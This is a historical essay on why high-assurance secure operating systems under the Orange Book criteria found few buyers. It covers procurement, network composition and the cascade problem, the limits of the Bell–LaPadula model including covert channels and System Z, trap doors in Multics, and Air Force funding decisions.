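The committee also examined 30 requests for proposals from 1989, 10 from the Defense Department and 20 from civil agencies. Five contained no security requirements. Only five of the 10 Defense Department requests called for products that met government security standards, and three of those did not specify an Orange Book class. The sample was small, but the Defense Department was supposed to be the main customer for rated products.

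Schaefer recalls a procurement officer who blocked an Air Force requirement for a B2 operating system or an equivalent. The officer ruled the requirement anticompetitive because Multics was the only B2 system on the Evaluated Products List and no other vendor could have obtained a rating in time. On that reasoning, the first vendor to reach a class could not count on any reward until a rival caught up, and rivals had little reason to try while agencies could not require the class.

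Other buyers asked for more than they needed. Schaefer remembers many contracts that specified an A1 product, and at least one that demanded A2 so that the system would not become obsolete. Often all the users had clearance for nearly everything on the machine, so a B1 product would have been enough. NCSC staff had to persuade these customers to accept lower classes, partly because the list of evaluated products then contained nothing above B2. A vendor who counted the requests for A1 would have overestimated how many customers needed it.

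### What customers could see

*Computers at Risk* draws on interviews with hardware and software vendors about why security was hard to sell. It acknowledges that market data were scarce and of doubtful quality, and it relies heavily on the committee members' own experience.

Buyers could easily judge speed, ease of use and price, but few could judge assurance. A manager who wanted an expensive secure system had to assess the risks and persuade superiors that the danger was real, while a cheap system needed no such argument. Customers told vendors which security features they would like, but never said they would refuse to buy a product without them. A company that introduced a secure product could charge extra for it for only a year or two before customers expected the same features as standard.

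Vendors also lost little by having no rating. The National Academies chapter reports that the absence of rated products had not noticeably reduced sales, because even agencies that nominally required a rating bought whatever was available and compatible with their existing equipment. Military Airlift Command, for example, had wanted a multilevel system since 1970. Around 1990 the Air Force adopted a database product from Sybase for the system the command used to monitor its airlifts. Sybase had designed the product to meet B1, but the NCSC had not evaluated it because the criteria for databases were still under review.

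Secure Computing had a similar experience. It gave customers the specifications and proofs for the mail guard in place of an A1 rating, and the military authorities approved installations based on those documents and independent tests. These customers cared about assurance but did not need the NCSC's rating to get it.

### The vicious circle

MacKenzie and Pottinger argue that cost and demand reinforced each other. Their account can be set out in four steps:

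1. A vendor spends extra money and time building a demonstrably secure system and taking it through evaluation.
2. The product reaches the market at a higher price than ordinary products, and with older technology.
3. Agencies buy the cheaper and newer alternative and relax their security requirements to do so.
4. The vendor has to recover its development costs from a small number of sales, so the price of each copy goes up, which drives away more buyers.

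The procurement officer in Schaefer's account illustrates another feedback loop. When vendors drop out, the list of rated products stays short, and agencies find it harder to justify a requirement that only one company can meet. Demand then weakens, which gives more vendors reason to leave. Export controls made the problem worse by putting foreign sales in doubt.

The circle explains why the market stayed small, but is a weaker explanation of why it started that way. A large customer could have broken the circle by ordering many copies and refusing substitutes. Something close to this happened with the STU-III, a secure telephone that the NSA developed with industry in the 1980s. Five companies competed to design it, and three made it. The price of secure voice and data equipment fell from more than $10,000 a unit to about $2,000, and in 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand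 of the telephones, mostly to lend to contractors. The price fell despite the NSA's strict security requirements, although a telephone is an easier case than an operating system because customers do not need it to run their existing programs.

The Orange Book was also meant to pool demand. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) notes that a small number of fixed ratings steers customers towards the same few kinds of product, so vendors can spread their costs over more sales. This seems to have worked at C2, where the "C2 by '92" policy, set out in a 1987 directive, covered shared computers that held classified or sensitive data at federal agencies and contractors. At the higher rating classes, the council found that many vendors and customers did not think the extra assurance was justified.

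### Whether the premium was large enough to matter

A premium of 22 or 26 per cent does not look large enough by itself to drive a type of product off the market. Suppose LOCK had sold 30 copies, about as many as SCOMP, and that assurance took the same share of its other expenses as of its labour. To recover the $23 million, each copy would have had to contribute about $770,000, or about $610,000 if the assurance had been free. With sales of 3,000, each copy would have had to contribute only about $7,700, even with the assurance included. In this example the number of buyers matters far more than the cost of assurance.

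The percentages understate the cost for a vendor that already had an operating system on sale, because they compare LOCK with a less thoroughly checked version of the same new system. Such a vendor could reach B1 by adding labels to its existing system, but B2 and above often meant building a separate product. Smith observes that multilevel systems usually cost more and ran more slowly than the same vendor's standard ones. For such a vendor, the extra cost of high assurance was closer to LOCK's whole budget than to a quarter of it, which helps explain why vendors stopped at B1. But a company can recover a large fixed cost if it sells enough copies, so this explanation still depends on a shortage of buyers.

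It is harder to tell how many more customers a lower price would have attracted. The best clue comes from the NCSC, whose managers could have used its own B2 system, Dockmaster, without buying anything. Schaefer could not persuade the director or most of the office chiefs to use Dockmaster or any other commercial product on the Evaluated Products List. He says trusted systems were not known for being easy to use, and that new users found the rules on reading and writing confusing and frustrating.

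## Personal computers and networks

The NCSC's own managers avoided Dockmaster, which was a time-sharing system. During the 1980s, many computer users were leaving time-sharing for workstations and personal computers. Some writers think this move was enough to end the Orange Book's use. Rothke (2001), in *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria?*, called it a standard for standalone systems that was "doomed by the advent of client-server computing", in which programs on users' machines fetch data from servers over a network.

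The move to personal computers and networks had three effects. Fewer people shared a machine with users they needed protection from. Evaluators had expected finished products but now faced networks that kept changing. New hardware also came out faster, so a secure design that took years to complete became outdated sooner.

### One machine and many terminals

The Orange Book's introduction traces the criteria to a task force on "remote-access, resource-sharing computer systems" that Willis Ware led from 1967. That year, Bernard Peters of the NSA asked how to build security into a large system with remote terminals. MacKenzie and Pottinger write that this question dominated computer security research for much of the next 20 years. According to Schaefer, the drafters explicitly aimed the seven classes at standalone computers, though many of them believed the same principles would work for networks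 and databases.

Developers who followed the Orange Book designed for the kind of computer it assumed. Honeywell's team designed LOCK, its A1 project, for many users at text-only terminals, with no graphics or windows. Smith says medium and large systems still usually worked this way in 1987, and that the design matched the Orange Book's implicit assumptions. The Orange Book did not cover network access, so the designers assumed they could add networking later. They added TCP/IP, the Internet's communication protocols, in 1992, five years into the project, and the company paid for it from its own research budget.

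The NCSC's rules for verification tools also tied developers to time-sharing. A1 developers had to use one of three tools that the NCSC had endorsed. Each tool had to be converted to run on Multics, the NCSC's own system, which took a great deal of work. Stephen Walker, the former Pentagon official, complained to MacKenzie and Pottinger that the NCSC demanded this just as everyone else was moving to stand-alone machines. He thought the conversions exhausted the tools' developers without improving the tools. Development of Multics itself ended in the mid-1980s.

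### A machine for each user

When a personal computer has only one user, its operating system does not need to protect that user's files from other users. An agency could also avoid the need for multilevel security by buying a separate computer for each classification level. In 1972, when the Anderson panel estimated the Air Force's losses, this would have meant buying another mainframe, but it became less expensive as computer prices fell.

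Agencies could treat whole networks the same way. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) describes a common practice of running a network at the level of its most secret data, with matching physical and administrative protection. Such a network did not have to meet any of the Orange Book's requirements.

Users of separate machines still had to exchange data. By the mid-1990s the Defense Department had more than two million computers, 10,000 local networks and 100 long-distance networks, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. A Trojan horse in a text editor works as well on a personal computer as on a mainframe, and it can use a network to send files out. The work of keeping secrets apart had largely moved from inside each machine to the connections between them.

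### Rating a network

A vendor can give evaluators a fixed version of an operating system, but a network often has several owners who keep attaching new machines to it. One way to cope was to rate the product and exclude the network. Military offices were increasingly using Windows NT, but as of summer 1996 its C2 rating applied only to stand-alone machines with their floppy disk drives disabled. The drives presumably had to be disabled because a user could otherwise start the machine from a floppy disk and run a different operating system, which would ignore Windows NT's access rules. Rothke's complaint that a stand-alone host offers plenty of security but little functionality fits this case.

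The armed services were slow to write the Orange Book into their own directives, partly because it gave them no guidance on complex connected systems. The NCSC tried to provide that guidance in July 1987 with the *Trusted Network Interpretation*, which it issued for a trial period of at least a year. The working group, which included Roger Schell, Walker and Leonard LaPadula, kept the existing classes and explained what each requirement meant for a network.

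They also distinguished two kinds of network. In a "single trusted system", one authority was responsible for the whole network. The network's sponsor first submitted an architecture that assigned each part of the security policy to particular components. Evaluators then treated the security functions across all components as one TCB and checked that the network as a whole met each requirement. Such a network could receive an ordinary Orange Book rating.

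The other kind of network connects systems that different authorities have approved separately. Two of these systems may exchange data only at levels that both are approved to handle. The National Computer Security Center conceded that rating such a network might not be practical, in which case the responsible official had to accept the risk without an evaluation. Any network that grew by connecting existing systems was likely to be of this kind.

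### Secure parts, insecure whole

These rules were needed because joining secure parts does not necessarily produce a secure whole. The *Trusted Network Interpretation* gives the example of two machines that each attach accurate labels to the data they send. If they encode the labels differently, a file marked Secret by one could arrive at the other with a label that means something else. The network would then fail the labelling requirement even though each machine meets it. The NCSC therefore required uniform labels across any network rated B1 or above.

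Machines that cannot handle security labels can still form a multilevel network if each works at a single level and suitable devices control the connections between them. A machine's rating therefore did not determine the rating of a network that contained it.

Connecting separately approved systems created a subtler danger known as the cascade problem. Suppose machine A holds Top Secret and Secret data, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. Machine B holds Secret and Confidential data, and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. A Secret-level link connects them, which the rules allow because both machines handle Secret data.

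1. An attacker defeats A's controls and relabels a Top Secret file as Secret.
2. The file crosses the link to B as ordinary Secret traffic.
3. The attacker defeats B's controls and relabels the file as Confidential, so that users with only a Confidential clearance can read it.

A single machine with this range of data and users would have needed a B3 rating, while machines A and B each needed only B1 or B2. The attacker has to defeat both machines, but that is easier than defeating one built to the B3 standard.

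In *The cascading problem for interconnected networks*, Millen and Schwartz (1988) proved that a simple "nesting" condition is enough to prevent this. For every pair of systems, either the two ranges of levels must not overlap or one must contain the other. A and B fail because their ranges overlap only at Secret and neither contains the other. The test is easy to apply, but somebody has to know the range of every system on the network and check again whenever a system joins.

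At an Air Force summer study in the late 1970s, before the Orange Book existed, specialists argued over whether anyone could verify the security of a system composed of subsystems. Schaefer still considered the question unresolved in 2004. He and several colleagues opposed publishing the *Trusted Network Interpretation* because people knew far less about building multilevel networks than about building a single secure operating system. In 1989 he and two co-authors published what he calls a somewhat disguised counterexample to a network architecture that met the interpretation's A1 requirements.

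His objection is strongest for whole networks. Evaluators could handle individual network products. In July 1990, for example, the National Computer Security Center issued its *Final Evaluation Report, Verdix Corporation, Secure Local Area Network*, which assessed that product as a component. The idea was to evaluate a component once and reuse the results in every network that included it, but the designer of each network still had to show that the components fitted together. In *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, "the essential question" is what anyone can claim about the overall behaviour of a mixed collection of products.

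### Blacker and the limits of its proof

Blacker, the set of devices that reached A1 in 1991, was the most ambitious attempt to bring high assurance to a network. The System Development Corporation built it for the Defense Data Network, which carried military data over long distances. MDWiki's *Blacker (security)* dates an earlier Blacker project to the late 1970s.

Blacker provided end-to-end encryption. In such a system, each computer connects to the network through a device that encrypts its messages, and only the receiving device can decrypt them. A control centre manages the keys and sets the rules for which computers may communicate, and the devices enforce those rules. Computers at different security levels can share one network because the switches between them carry only encrypted messages.

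The design proof covered Blacker's access rules but not its communications security, which includes encryption. MacKenzie and Pottinger link this to a split within the NSA. Its communications security specialists thought in probabilities and accepted a code if an enemy was extremely unlikely to break it, while its computer security specialists had hoped for provably impenetrable systems. Blacker's developers considered writing a single policy for access rules and communications security. But they knew of no practical example of a formal specification for communications security, and they had a product to deliver. They concluded that a combined policy was beyond the state of the art and more than A1 required.

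The A1 proof did not cover encryption, Blacker's main means of protecting messages in transit. It also could not show that the encryption and the access rules worked correctly together, so the composition problem arose inside a single product.

Even the part that the developers did prove was difficult. The Bell–LaPadula model requires a designer to decide which things are subjects and which are objects, and this is not always clear on a network. The team repeatedly had to return to first principles, and on average it wrote and proved each specification about three times before finding the right level of detail. Secrecy also caused trouble, because the developers wanted colleagues to be able to review the specifications, as was usual in computer security, but communications security specialists traditionally kept such designs secret. The team kept the specifications of the overall system unclassified,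 for official use only, and classified those of the devices at Secret or higher.

Blacker received its A1 rating after five years of evaluation. The rating shows that developers with a government customer and a narrowly defined job could meet A1 on a network, but it did not cover the computers that Blacker connected.

### Secure designs on ageing hardware

The evidence that faster hardware cycles hurt high assurance comes from a few cases. LOCK ran on a Motorola 68020 processor in a machine from a small company that, Smith believes, later left the business. It performed at about 97 per cent of the speed of that company's own version of Unix, well above the government's target of 80 per cent, so its security features slowed it only slightly. LOCK was hurt more by staying on that hardware while other vendors moved to newer processors. Digital Equipment's VAX security kernel had a similar problem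 because its intended hardware was near the end of its life before full field testing began.

Moving a high-assurance system to new hardware was harder than moving an ordinary one because the TCB included the hardware. A vendor with a C2 system had to adapt its standard operating system to each new machine anyway. Short hardware cycles therefore hurt the higher classes more, although much of the harm depended on how long development and evaluation took. LOCK's designers tried to make moving easier by putting security decisions in a separate processor that they could attach to different computers.

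### Why networks should have increased demand

Schell (2013, first published in 1979) warned that the potential damage from a break-in was growing as people concentrated sensitive information in computers and linked the computers into large networks. On this view, the spread of networks should have helped high assurance, because an attacker no longer needed a terminal on the target machine and one weak system could expose others.

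The A1 ratings partly support Schell. All four in Lipner's table went to products with some connection to networking. Lipner explains that Honeywell originally meant SCOMP to handle communications between a Multics mainframe and its terminals. The others were Blacker, Boeing's secure local area network and Gemini's "Trusted Network Processor". But Smith notes that SCOMP and the Boeing and Gemini products never found a market outside a narrow group of defence customers.

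The government also still needed multilevel security. *Code blue for MLS* (August 1996), a column in GCN, a trade paper for government computer buyers, reported that the NSA had admitted multilevel security was still years off and would concentrate on just two levels, Secret and unclassified. The mail guard that Secure Computing had developed from LOCK already connected networks at those two levels. The company also based Sidewinder, a commercial firewall that controlled traffic between private networks and the Internet, on LOCK's security architecture. Its engineers had found a use on networks for high-assurance techniques designed for time-sharing systems, which had lost their market.

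The platform change therefore explains well why LOCK in its original form, or a secure VAX, was hard to sell, but not why so few companies started again with a secure workstation or server. Smith thought LOCK's design could have scaled down to a workstation. Rothke's version also does not explain the growth in C2 and B1 ratings after 1990, since products with those ratings faced the same move to networks.

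The shift to personal computers and networks may also partly explain the lack of new high-assurance products, because a network does not inherit the ratings of its components. An agency that bought an A1 server would still not have had an A1 network, so the rating was worth less to the customers who cared most about assurance. This mattered much less to buyers who wanted C2 only to satisfy a procurement rule. Schaefer, who complained in 2004 that almost nobody sold anything as secure as Multics had been, offers another reason. He doubted that any vendor would write a completely new operating system for a networked world, because the system would have to support everything from wireless games to films on demand in order to sell.

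## Whether the criteria defended against the right threats

Buyers would have had more reason to wait for a new secure operating system if it had protected them from what they feared most. The Orange Book's upper classes concentrated on preventing leaks of classified data to people without clearance. According to the fourth explanation for the decline of high assurance, most users had other worries, and the rules against leaks got in the way of their work.

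### Why file permissions cannot stop a Trojan horse

The danger was real, and ordinary file permissions could not deal with it. The planner whose text editor hides a Trojan horse could forbid everyone else to open the Secret flight schedule, but that would not protect the editor's copy, which has its own permissions. Schaefer also mentions Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's proof that no general method can determine whether a set of discretionary permissions could eventually give a particular user access to a file.

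Labels that the editor cannot change stop the copy only when it would move data to a lower level. If everything on the machine has the same label, the copy goes through, and Schaefer points out that the structure and proof behind an A1 rating do not prevent it. An A1 system would still have been harder to break into than a C2 one, but a company whose data all had the same sensitivity gained nothing from the labels.

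### Altered records and lost service

Most organisations that discussed computer security in the 1970s worried about reliability and interruptions to service. Schaefer recalls that banks were far more concerned about unauthorised changes to transactions than about disclosure.

The Bell–LaPadula rules do little to prevent such changes. They ban writing down but allow writing up, so an Unclassified program may alter a Secret file it has no right to read. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, lists this as a separate type of access, "append". Vendors could forbid it, but the model does not require them to.

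In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a comparison of military and commercial security policies. They argued that businesses mainly need to prevent fraud and error, and have long done so in two ways. Staff may change records only through approved procedures, such as one that enters every payment in two accounts so that the books balance. Companies also divide jobs so that the person who orders goods cannot approve the payment for them. Secrecy labels cannot express either rule, because the rules depend on which program changes the record and who carried out the previous step.

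The paper prompted a workshop that October on integrity, the field's term for protection against improper changes. Businesses wanted this protection most, but the NCSC, one of the workshop's sponsors, was still helping to define it four years after publishing the Orange Book. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the meeting laid a foundation for defining a model of integrity.

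A simpler integrity model had existed since 1975, when Ken Biba inverted the rules of Bell–LaPadula. In Biba's model, a program may read data of higher integrity but not alter it. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel security* gives the example of a heart monitor whose ordinary users can read the calibration data but cannot change it. Microsoft later built a version of this model into Windows, which treats the web browser and anything it downloads as low-integrity and stops them from altering most files. They can still read most files, so the design protects data from tampering but not from theft, which reverses the Orange Book's priorities.

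Some government agencies also complained that the Orange Book had no explicit requirements against deadlocks and other failures that deny people service. Schaefer and his colleagues had to defend the omission. Making systems robust was still largely a research problem, and researchers had shown that popular methods for improving reliability generally created new covert channels, which could leak secrets.

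### Files that nobody else could open

Military users had difficulties too. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s, was an early attempt to enforce classification by computer. Schaefer wrote its mathematical model. ADEPT-50 raised the label on whatever the user saved, instead of refusing to write secret data to a lower level. A new or modified file received the highest classification and all the categories of the files opened during the session, so only people with access to all of those files could open it.

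Suppose Ali opens three files in turn:

| File opened | Label | People with access | What a file saved next would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply list | Confidential | Ali, Beth, Carl, Dana | Confidential; Ali, Beth, Carl, Dana |
| Convoy schedule | Secret | Ali, Beth, Carl | Secret; Ali, Beth, Carl |
| Weapons inventory | Secret, nuclear | Ali, Dana | Secret, nuclear; Ali |

If Ali now corrects a typing error in the supply list, the system raises the file from Confidential to Secret with the nuclear category. Beth, Carl and Dana can no longer open it, even though it contains no new information. Schaefer recalls that this happened constantly to users at the Pentagon's command centre during the Vietnam War, and that they found the rule confusing and frustrating.

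ADEPT-50 came before Bell–LaPadula, whose basic rules block a forbidden write instead of relabelling the file. But many later systems also raised a program's level automatically as it read more sensitive data. Ross Anderson writes that their files chronically tended to become overclassified. Some system components collected so many labels that no user could access them. Developers then moved these components into the TCB, which made evaluation more expensive and weakened assurance.

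The Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment tried multilevel security on e-mail. Lipner writes that the experiment showed a system based on Bell–LaPadula to be almost unusable for e-mail and difficult to use securely. An officer reading a Secret message may want to forward its one Unclassified paragraph, but Bell–LaPadula forbids this as writing down, even if the paragraph is harmless.

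The rules suited other work better. Informal reports suggest that programmers and analysts at the Air Force Data Service Center found them useful. But the NCSC had assumed that commercial customers in general would want mandatory controls. Lipner published a paper on their commercial uses in 1982, but he writes that by 1990 businesses clearly did not require them and would not use them.

### Exceptions that the model did not cover

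Developers made multilevel systems workable by exempting trusted subjects, such as print spoolers, from the ban on writing down. Ross Anderson gives the example of a word processor that helps an intelligence analyst edit a Top Secret document down to Secret. The model has no rule for deciding whether the program has removed enough, so developers have to establish that another way.

Even a trusted program that works as designed can leak information. Rushby describes one that copies a Confidential file into another Confidential file. While it is running, a second program raises the source file to Secret and adds Secret material. The trusted program keeps copying, so the Secret material ends up in a Confidential file. The program's designers had not considered that a file's label might change during the copy.

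Lipner describes the resulting dilemma: systems that followed the model without exceptions were unusable, but the exceptions undermined the model's soundness.

Covert channels were a further problem. One of them, which Rushby credits to a discovery by P. S. Tasker of MITRE, uses only operations that the model permits. Suppose a Trojan horse running at Secret has access to ten Unclassified files:

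1. It reads a Secret file and selects ten bits to leak.
2. For each bit that is a one, it opens the corresponding Unclassified file for reading. For each zero, it leaves the file closed.
3. It closes the Secret file and lowers its own level to Unclassified.
4. It checks which of the ten files are open, works out the ten bits and writes them to an Unclassified file.

The program never reads up or writes down, so the model counts every step as secure.

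Other covert channels came from the scheduler and similar programs that share out a machine's resources. Schaefer writes that analysts could always find a way to send signals through these programs, even if the programs met their specifications. This was one reason researchers stopped calling their systems "secure" and called them "trusted" instead.

Ross Anderson says that one bit per second is about the lowest covert-channel rate that developers have consistently achieved in ordinary operating systems. At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph would take about 93 days to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes. An agency might therefore accept the risk for photographs but not for keys.

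### System Z

Bell and LaPadula's theorem that security is inductive encouraged some large claims. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that such proofs made a kernel's design "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered.

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory questioned how much the theorem showed. In a 1983 note he reversed the ban on writing down, so that programs could move information only from higher levels to lower ones, and proved an essentially identical theorem. Rushby explains that the theorem depends on moving through the system's states one at a time, so it works for any property that can be checked in each state, whether or not that property is a sensible definition of security.

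McLean's better-known example, System Z, followed in 1987. It works like this:

1. The system starts in a secure state. It holds a Secret war plan, which an uncleared user cannot open.
2. A user makes a request. In response, the system relabels every file as Unclassified, lowers the level at which each program may write, and gives everyone permission to open everything.
3. The new state passes every test in the model. Nobody can read up, because no file has a label above anyone's clearance. Nobody can write down, because the system has lowered the writing levels to match the files.
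4. The uncleared user opens the war plan, and the system is still in a secure state.

System Z therefore meets the theorem's conditions while disclosing every secret it holds. The definition applies to each state separately and does not require changes of label to be justified. Rushby had noticed the same gap in 1986, in the model's rule for reclassifying files. One condition in that rule stops untrusted programs from downgrading a file. The formal definition of security does not require this condition, but Rushby calls it "utterly essential" to real security.

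Bell replied in 1988 in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*. He agreed that System Z met the model's definition but denied that this exposed a flaw. He compared the model to Newton's account of the solar system, which is useful although it leaves things out. The model covered three aspects of security, and designers could add others, such as "tranquility". Strong tranquility means that labels never change while the system is running, and weak tranquility means that they change only when an authorized person asks.

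Bell also argued that a system might need to downgrade everything. Soldiers at a forward observation post might carry a computer that has to destroy its data before they are captured. It would overwrite every file and then relabel the empty files as Unclassified. The model does not represent the overwriting, so in the model this computer looks like System Z.

Bell's reply is convincing as advice to engineers, since an evaluator would almost certainly notice an operation that relabelled every file. But McLean had shown that a design proof alone could not establish that secrets were safe, because someone still had to judge whether each permitted change made sense. Schell's term "penetration-proof" was therefore too strong. Proof was still useful, and on LOCK it uncovered a quarter of the known flaws in multilevel security. Users complained about the rules rather than the theorem, so the dispute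 probably lost vendors few sales.

### Strong evidence only with labels

Because the Orange Book tied evidence to features, a customer who wanted strong evidence had to accept the features too. Suppose a vendor built a simple transaction system for banks and proved that its code enforced their access rules. Without secrecy labels, the system could not have been rated higher than C2, the same rating as an ordinary operating system with passwords and an audit log.

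The supporters of MITRE's menu had foreseen this. They argued that a system limited to fixed transactions did not need everything the Orange Book's upper classes required if remote users had no way to run anything else.

Some features ended up in a class for reasons that had little to do with assurance. One was the ability to list people who must not have access to a file, which went into B3 by elimination. The NCSC's Dan Edwards reasoned that C2 already had the burden of auditing, B1 was supposed to add only labels, B2 was already hard enough, and A1 was supposed to add only formal methods. The drafters had also not settled what should happen if a user appeared on both the permitted and forbidden lists, and as far as Schaefer knows, nobody ever resolved this satisfactorily.

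Schaefer still prefers fixed classes to a menu, but he regrets that the Orange Book never identified which requirements its authors considered less important. He thinks there might have been more A1 products if it had. He describes two candidates, KVM/370 and another system of the same type, that met A1's demands for architecture and proof but lacked basic features from the C classes. Rating both would have raised the A1 total from four to six, so this problem can explain only a small part of the shortage.

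### How rated products fared under attack

In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to make a business of finding flaws in commercial software. Lipner writes that their work showed that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He saw the problem up close, since he later ran the Microsoft programme that set security practices for its developers.

His remark concerns commercial products in the first years of the Common Criteria, and he supports it with a 2008 talk at a Common Criteria conference. Most Orange Book evaluations had been at C2 and B1, so the evidence is mainly about ratings that required security features and documents but little analysis of the design. It suggests that these ratings did not make products much harder to attack, as does Schaefer's complaint that Windows NT and Windows 2000, which he describes as C2 systems, needed constant security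 patches.

Lipner's evidence does not show how B2, B3 and A1 systems would have done. There were few of them, and attackers had far more reason to study Windows. Schaefer maintains that the architecture required at B2 and above can resist large classes of attack, but he argues from the design, not from a record of attacks. The penetration tests on Multics support both sides. Evaluators found five serious flaws in a system famous for its security, but they found them before awarding the rating.

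### The case for deliberate subversion

Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who broke into Multics for the Air Force in the early 1970s, think the Orange Book's upper classes addressed the right threat. Their 2002 paper, *Thirty Years Later*, argues that a professional attacker would rather plant malicious software in a system than hunt for accidental flaws.

They had tested the idea by planting a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, in the Multics development machine at MIT. Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon with its regular software. The trap door was harmless as written, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. They hinted at it in their published 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

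They had also warned that an attacker could tamper with a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler could then insert a trap door whenever it translated the operating system, and copy the tampering into each new version of itself. Customers who rebuilt the system from clean source code would still get the trap door. This warning led to an A1 requirement that vendors build new versions from source with a compiler kept under strict control. Digital Equipment took similar precautions with its VAX security kernel, keeping the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network.

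A ban on writing data to a lower classification level would not have stopped any of these trap doors, because they were inside the software that enforced the ban. The defence against them was a small kernel and a closely guarded development process, which the Orange Book required only in its upper classes. A bank could have benefited from that defence as much as an air force, but the Orange Book gave no high-assurance rating to a system without labels.

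By 2002 viruses and other malicious programs were common on the Internet and spread easily over networks. Karger and Schell saw this as confirming their warnings and complained that current systems were weaker than Multics had been. Multics had almost no buffer overflows, which were among the most common ways to break into computers in 2002. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than fits in the space reserved for it and overwrites whatever is next to it. Karger and Schell credit Multics's programming language and hardware, which predated the Orange Book, so the example is a better argument for careful design than for evaluation.

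Viruses also exposed a weakness in the Orange Book's approach. In 1983 Fred Cohen used a virus, written in eight hours, to penetrate a system believed to be multilevel secure. The Bell–LaPadula rules allow a virus to copy itself from a low level to a high one, where it can use a covert channel to send secrets back down.

The mismatch explains well why high assurance found so few commercial buyers, and Lipner thinks the NCSC's leaders probably shifted their efforts to C2 partly because they had accepted the model's limits. The mismatch explains less well why vendors who sold to the military stopped at B1. The drafters decided late in the process that B1 should also ban writing down, so that programmers would face the same rules in every class with labels. Users of B1 systems therefore faced the same restrictions as users of the higher classes, yet the number of B1 ratings grew. Some users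 may have avoided the restrictions, since Ross Anderson says many customers installed multilevel systems without using the multilevel features.

The NCSC had trouble persuading even other parts of the government that the threat was serious. While it was trying to make the Orange Book a Defense Department standard, more than one agency wanted to keep it optional, arguing that there was "no validated computer security threat".

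## Government policy: funding, export controls and changing priorities

The fifth explanation for the decline of high assurance is that the technology was sound but the government failed to support it. One of the main advocates of this view is Roger Schell, who proposed the security kernel and was later the NCSC's deputy director. He gave his account of the decisions involved to the historian Yost (2012) in *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D*. Schell had a commercial stake in the argument, because he co-founded one company that sold high-assurance systems and ran another.

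### Project Guardian

From 1971 to 1976 Schell ran the Air Force's work on computer security, which cost about $9 million by his estimate. Much of it concerned Multics, which at first had no labels for classified data. Honeywell's engineers predicted that adding mandatory controls would make every job take four times as long, and the company did not want to try.

Schell's team changed Honeywell's mind with a demonstration. Honeywell executives watched Paul Karger print the password of one of their colleagues. Their system administrator suggested that the team had found it on a discarded printout, then chose a new password and gave a written copy to a Honeywell vice president. Karger printed that one too. Honeywell agreed to pay half the cost of the new controls, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid the other half. The finished version ran slightly faster than the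 old one because the programmers had also tidied up the code.

The labelled version of Multics still had no security kernel. Project Guardian, which involved Honeywell, MIT and MITRE, was an attempt to rebuild Multics around one, and it also included Honeywell's development of SCOMP. But the Pentagon's research and engineering office cut Schell's budget every year. According to Schell, its officials first said that a high-assurance multilevel system was impossible, and eventually said that "even if successful, [it] would not be useful", because time-sharing wasted computers. He kept finding money elsewhere, including funds for SCOMP that had been set aside for paper and printer ribbons.

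The arrangements collapsed in 1976. Lipner writes that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. Schell remembers the Air Force arguing that it should not have to pay for something the Army and Navy also needed.

Lipner and Schell disagree about how far Project Guardian had got when it was cancelled. Lipner says it stopped early in the design phase, while Schell says MIT had a formal specification and a fairly detailed design. In a 1982 talk that named candidates for each Orange Book class, Schell gave the version of Multics that the project would have produced as his example for B3. The cancellation therefore deprived the NCSC of a likely high-assurance system, though the system might not have lasted long, since development of Multics ended in the mid-1980s. SCOMP survived because ARPA took over its funding, and it became the first system rated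 A1.

### A contract that required a kernel

Schell's best evidence that government buying could produce high assurance comes from the same period. Strategic Air Command needed a network, later called SACDIN, to send new targets to its Minuteman missiles. An enemy who altered those messages could redirect a missile, so Schell's office required a security kernel and a formal model. Ken Biba wrote his integrity model for this project.

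Computer companies protested that nobody could deliver such a system, and the Air Force withdrew its request for bids. Schell's superiors told him to remove every reference to a security kernel. He substituted a different term, kept the definitions unchanged and reissued the request. IBM had been among the loudest protesters, but it bid, won the contract and hired Biba to lead that part of the work. Schell believes that the system would have met A1. It was still running decades later, when a senior officer complained to Schell that spare parts were no longer available.

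SACDIN shows that a vendor could build a high-assurance system when a customer insisted on one. But the Air Force was paying for a special system to control nuclear missiles, and IBM had much less reason to redesign the operating system it sold to everyone else. Schell recalls that after the difficult introduction of its System/360 computers, IBM's management resolved never to bring out another new operating system, and said so whenever anyone suggested a security kernel.

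### From commissioning systems to rating products

Stephen Walker, who managed computer security research at ARPA, kept the field going after 1976. By the late 1970s the agency was wholly or partly funding at least four projects, including SCOMP and KVM/370. Government contractors did all this work, even at Honeywell, where a separate contracting division built SCOMP. Lipner thinks the researchers had not yet faced the problem of getting their techniques into commercial products.

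Walker moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and adopted the strategy of rating products that vendors developed themselves. Lipner could not establish exactly why he chose this strategy. Sheila Brand, the Orange Book's principal author, traced it to a 1977 workshop on computer auditing that Walker attended, but the workshop's report does not explicitly propose evaluating commercial products.

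The new strategy moved most of the financial risk to vendors. When an agency commissioned a secure system, it paid for the development. Under Walker's plan, the government paid only for the evaluation, and the vendor paid to develop the product with no guarantee of orders. Vendors still disliked this less than building to government specifications.

Schell says companies cooperated because they took the creation of the NCSC as a sign that the government would buy secure products. The NCSC expected agencies to require A1 for some purposes and B2 for others, but Schell admits it was wrong. Agencies often waived such requirements, as described in the section on costs. Vendors seem to have had doubts about A1, the highest class, from the start, since they commented extensively on the lower classes in the draft criteria but contributed almost nothing on A1.

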